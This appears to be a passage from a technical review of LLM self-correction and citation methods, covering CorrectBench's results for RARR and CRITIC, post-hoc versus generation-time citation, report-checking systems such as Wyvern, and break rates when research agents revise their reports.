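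A separate experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more informative because it reports fixed and broken answers separately. Across GPQA, AQuA and HotpotQA, RARR fixed 47.1% of wrong answers and broke 4.5% of right ones. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions without a search, fixed 40.8% and broke 7.5%. At RARR's rates, correction would stop helping once a model got about 91% of its answers right without it.

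However, the answers in this experiment came from several models, so Claude was often correcting another model's mistakes, which may be easier than finding its own. The rates also imply that RARR should have raised Claude's HotpotQA score by about 2 points, but in the main results the score fell by 0.9.

### CRITIC's reported loss on GSM8K

CorrectBench's main table and appendix give inconsistent results for CRITIC. The main table covers only two datasets, with a loss of 9.0 points on GSM8K and a gain of 1.8 on CommonsenseQA. But the appendix lists GSM8K scores for each model, and these average 86.5% both before and after CRITIC. It is therefore unclear whether CorrectBench reverses the original result, in which CRITIC raised ChatGPT's GSM8K score by 5.7 points. The appendix has no CRITIC scores for CommonsenseQA, but it does have scores for HotpotQA, with an average gain of 2.5 points.

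| Model | GSM8K baseline | Change with CRITIC, GSM8K | Change with CRITIC, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | −12.4 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.2 | −15.8 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91.1 | −11.8 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8 | −1.0 | +6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | +3.6 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 | +6.3 | +1.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | +27.4 | +16.8 |
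| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1 | −0.8 | +2.4 |

GPT-3.5, the closest match to the model Gou and colleagues used, gained 3.6 points, broadly in line with their result. The losses are concentrated in three models and do not show in the average because QwQ-32B gained 27.4 points. Without QwQ-32B, CRITIC lowered average GSM8K accuracy by 3.4 points.

One likely cause is that CorrectBench's baseline solves the problems in words, while its version of CRITIC writes Python programs. A model that reasons better in words than in code could lose accuracy from this switch before any correction begins. Gou and colleagues compared programs before and after correction, so their gain didn't include the switch. The high baselines also matter. If CRITIC fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates as in the original GSM8K test, it would stop helping at a baseline accuracy of about 88%, and six of these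 nine models started above 90%.

The prompt may also have hurt the smaller models, because the program in one of its worked examples uses an undefined variable and would crash. The prompt also includes a solution to the problem about Janet's ducks, which the paper prints as one of its CRITIC test results. Seeing the solution to a test question gives a model an unfair advantage, so including it can't explain the losses.

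The models in CorrectBench may not have written critiques as Gou and colleagues intended. In the printed result for the Janet's ducks problem, the "critique" only repeats the program. In a HotpotQA example, the supposed Google result contains no text from a web page. It lists two article titles under the label "supporting_facts", which is also the name of a field in HotpotQA's own annotations. CorrectBench is therefore weak evidence about CRITIC, whether the scores went up or down.

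### Reasoning models and the cost of correction

The CorrectBench paper concludes that reasoning models gain little from further correction because they already check their work. Its results support this for DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model because the model's training drew on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. RARR changed DeepSeek-V3's score by an average of only 0.3 points across the seven datasets, though the score rose 9.0 points on GPQA and fell 9.3 on HumanEval. But QwQ-32B gained an average of 16.6 points, probably because its baseline was so poor. The paper reports only baseline scores for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are clearer examples of reasoning models.

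Correction generally took longer than a direct answer, and DeepSeek-V3 took notably longer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The paper charts the response times without listing the figures, but it gives token counts for the MATH problems. A direct answer used 791 tokens and was right 68.5% of the time. RATT, which searches the web while it reasons, used 2,185 tokens and three calls to reach 78.7%. Chain-of-thought prompting used 1,804 tokens to reach 69.5%, so it was not very efficient on this test, although the paper's abstract describes it as an efficient alternative.

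The paper's text has other errors. It gives Chain-of-Verification's gain on GPQA as 23.24 points, while the table gives 18.85. It also names Reflexion as one of the two most accurate methods on the MATH problems, although RARR and Chain-of-Verification scored higher. Reflexion's printed transcript includes the message "Answer is CORRECT", which suggests that the method also had the advantage of access to the answer key, as in CRITIC's oracle setting.

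### Citing while writing or afterwards

CorrectBench doesn't test attribution, which RARR was built to improve. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that cite sources as they write with models that add citations to a finished draft.

They used four datasets: ALCE, which has open questions; LongBench-Cite, which has questions about long documents; REASONS, which has sentences from scientific papers that need a citation; and FEVER. They tested several methods of each kind, nearly all of them with Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the two basic methods that use retrieval, which differ mainly in when they add citations. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, and "coverage" is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer.

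| Dataset | Correctness: during → afterwards | Coverage: during → afterwards | Seconds: during → afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 → 34.0 | 34.0 → 62.0 | 6.5 → 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7 → 9.3 | 57.7 → 78.0 | 5.5 → 5.8 |
| REASONS | 28.2 → 27.2 | 80.2 → 81.4 | 4.1 → 10.1 |
| FEVER | 76.9 → 67.1 | 70.2 → 75.4 | 3.0 → 2.8 |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. The trade-off was extreme on FEVER, where a more elaborate method that cites while writing had 93.7% correctness but only 27.2% coverage. The more elaborate method for citing afterwards had 76.6% correctness and 74.4% coverage.

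The coverage figures call for some caution because Saxena and colleagues define coverage almost exactly as they define citation recall, yet the two can differ widely. With retrieval on ALCE, adding citations after generation had a recall of 27.7% and a coverage of 62.0%, and they don't explain the gap.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that citation quality depends mainly on retrieval. On FEVER, retrieval raised correctness from 27.2% to 76.9% for citing while writing, and from 21.2% to 67.1% for citing afterwards. It also helped on LongBench-Cite and REASONS. On ALCE, however, citing afterwards scored 88.1% without retrieval and 34.0% with it. The version without retrieval may have been given the relevant sentences directly, in which case adding a search could only make the evidence worse.

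Two librarians also rated 100 answers for each combination of method and dataset. They judged that every claim was supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of answers with citations added during writing. They found citations that were fabricated or came from outside the reference collection in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. These averages include methods that had no retrieval, but both error rates are high.

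Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is generated as the default for high-stakes uses. The results support this for users who want to find as many relevant sources as possible. They don't show that checking afterwards makes a text more accurate, because most of the work is attaching sources rather than correcting claims. The paper mentions RARR as a related method but doesn't test it.

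### Checking a report claim by claim

A long report contains far more claims than the short passages RARR was tested on, and five snippets can't support them all. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web, writes a technical report with figures and tables, and then checks the report against the sources it cites.

The checking phase starts by splitting the report into paragraphs and each paragraph into single claims, much as FIDES does with short answers. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, then compares each claim with summaries of all the sources cited in its paragraph. It reads the full texts only if the summaries don't seem to support the claim. It also writes a short explanation of its verdict.

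Another model call then revises the paragraph, using the whole section, the unsupported claims, the explanations and the source summaries. The model rewords claims that are only imprecise and removes the others. A final step adjusts the headings if they no longer match the text. Unlike RARR, Wyvern therefore rewords or removes claims that no source supports as well as those a source contradicts.

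The table shows the results for 27 reports. Citation recall is the share of claims that the cited sources support, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant.

| Measure | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall, all claims | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| Citation recall, claims with a citation | 84.3% | 94.6% |
| Citation precision | 67.2% | 75.5% |

Checking removed most of the unsupported claims in paragraphs with citations. About a quarter of all claims still lacked support, and the gap between the two recall figures implies that most of these had no citation. Uncited claims have no source to check against, so RARR's approach of searching for new evidence would be more useful for them.

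STORM, an earlier report-writing system, had a citation recall of 52.3%. Wyvern's recall was already higher before checking, and revision added 12.9 points, bringing its lead to 21.5 points.

Language models did the scoring, but a human check of 60 claims matched their judgments on 56. The scores don't measure how much useful content Wyvern removed. Deletion can raise this kind of score even when it removes claims that the source supports, as the Leiden repair experiment showed. Motetti and colleagues also had volunteers compare Wyvern's reports with those of other systems, but not with the versions before revision.

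One evaluator found a clearly false statement in a Wyvern report. The statement had passed the check because the cited source contained the same error, and Wyvern has no step for checking whether a source is correct.

### Deciding when to revise

Checking every claim takes a lot of computation, so some systems revise only the drafts that seem to need it. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which writes fact-checking articles of 250 to 450 words from a claim, a verdict and a set of source documents. The system revises a draft if it has fewer than three citations, uses fewer than two different sources, or contains a substantial factual sentence without a citation. It discards any revision that is too short or too long, or that has lost all its citations.

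These tests take little compute, but they check only whether citations are present, not whether they support the text. A false article with a citation after every sentence would pass without revision.

A separate citation check then uses an entailment model. For each uncited factual sentence, it looks for a supporting passage and adds a citation if it finds one. It also removes citations to sources outside the supplied set, and can drop one of several citations for a sentence if the others are enough. But as Hasan and colleagues describe the check, no step removes a sentence's only citation when it points to a real document that doesn't support the sentence. The check changes only citations, so any false statement stays in the article.

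### Adding one point and losing three

Revising a long report can damage parts that were already good. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested whether five research agents can revise their own reports in response to feedback. The agents were OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu.

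The 266 research questions each came with a list of points that experts thought a good report should cover. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether a report covered each point fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then gave the agent one of three kinds of feedback:

- Content feedback asked it to add or correct one point that the report had missed.
- Format feedback asked for a change of presentation, such as a glossary or bold type.
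- Self-reflection feedback only told it to reflect on the report and revise it.

A language model wrote the content and format feedback in the style of a user. To measure damage, Chen and colleagues calculated a break rate:

$$\text{break rate} = \frac{\text{covered points whose score fell after revision}}{\text{points at least partly covered before revision}}.$$

A drop from full to partial coverage counts as damage, so not every broken point disappeared from the report.

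| Agent | Requested content added | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents nearly always made the requested content change, but they also damaged existing content. Averaged over the three kinds of feedback, each agent's break rate, the share of points already covered that it weakened or lost, was between 16% and 28%. At a break rate of about 30%, an agent asked to add an eleventh point to a ten-point report would add it but weaken or lose three of the original ten. For four of the five agents, overall coverage fell after content feedback on every dataset, by up to 11.5 points.

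One user asked only for more varied sentence lengths in a report on the software company Palantir. The revised passage dropped the description of Foundry, Palantir's product for commercial clients, and added a claim that the company had first appealed to governments "hungry for answers post-9/11". RARR's limit on the size of edits would probably have prevented these changes, but it would also have blocked some legitimate revisions.

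These results depend on GPT-4.1-mini's judgments, but a human check suggests most of the damage is real. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 points that the model marked as broken and agreed with about 95% of its judgments on the original reports and 97% on the revised ones.

### Lost citations and attempted fixes

Citations also got worse. For Perplexity's agent, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 56 to 67 points after self-reflection, depending on the dataset. This was mainly because 68% of its revised reports had no citations. For OpenAI's agent, the share fell by 10 to 17 points after content feedback. DR Tulu's share changed least, by between −5.8 and +1.0 points across all kinds of feedback.

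More rounds of feedback didn't solve the problem. On a subset of 75 questions, Chen and colleagues kept giving content feedback until each report reached its fourth version. By then, coverage was 9 to 26 points below what it would have been if the agents had made every requested change and damaged nothing. Agents also undid earlier corrections. Perplexity's agent made 90% of the requested additions in its second version, but its fourth version contained only 66% of all the additions requested up to that point.

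Coverage improved more when the agent was given several missing points at once, and break rates fell as the number of points increased. A user with five corrections would therefore do better to send them together, at least with these agents.

The researchers also tried two fixes on the agents from OpenAI and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a step-by-step edit plan that included an instruction to leave everything else alone. In the second, a separate model, Qwen3-30B, edited the report and could search the web when it needed more information. The table shows the results for content feedback. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of cited claims that their sources support.

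| Agent | Method | Change in coverage | Break rate | Change in citation support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Comment only | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| OpenAI | Edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| OpenAI | Separate editor | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | Comment only | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate editor | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

The separate editor preserved the most content, which supports RARR's use of a distinct editing step with narrow instructions. But it also left both agents' reports with the weakest citations. A system with such an editor would need to recheck citations after every revision.

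A larger model may do less damage when it revises. In a test on ten questions, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had a break rate of 19.1% after content feedback, 8.4% after format feedback and 4.6% after self-reflection, where the user only asked it to reflect and revise. These rates are lower than o4-mini's, but ten questions are too few for a reliable comparison. Citation support still fell by 21.7 points after self-reflection.
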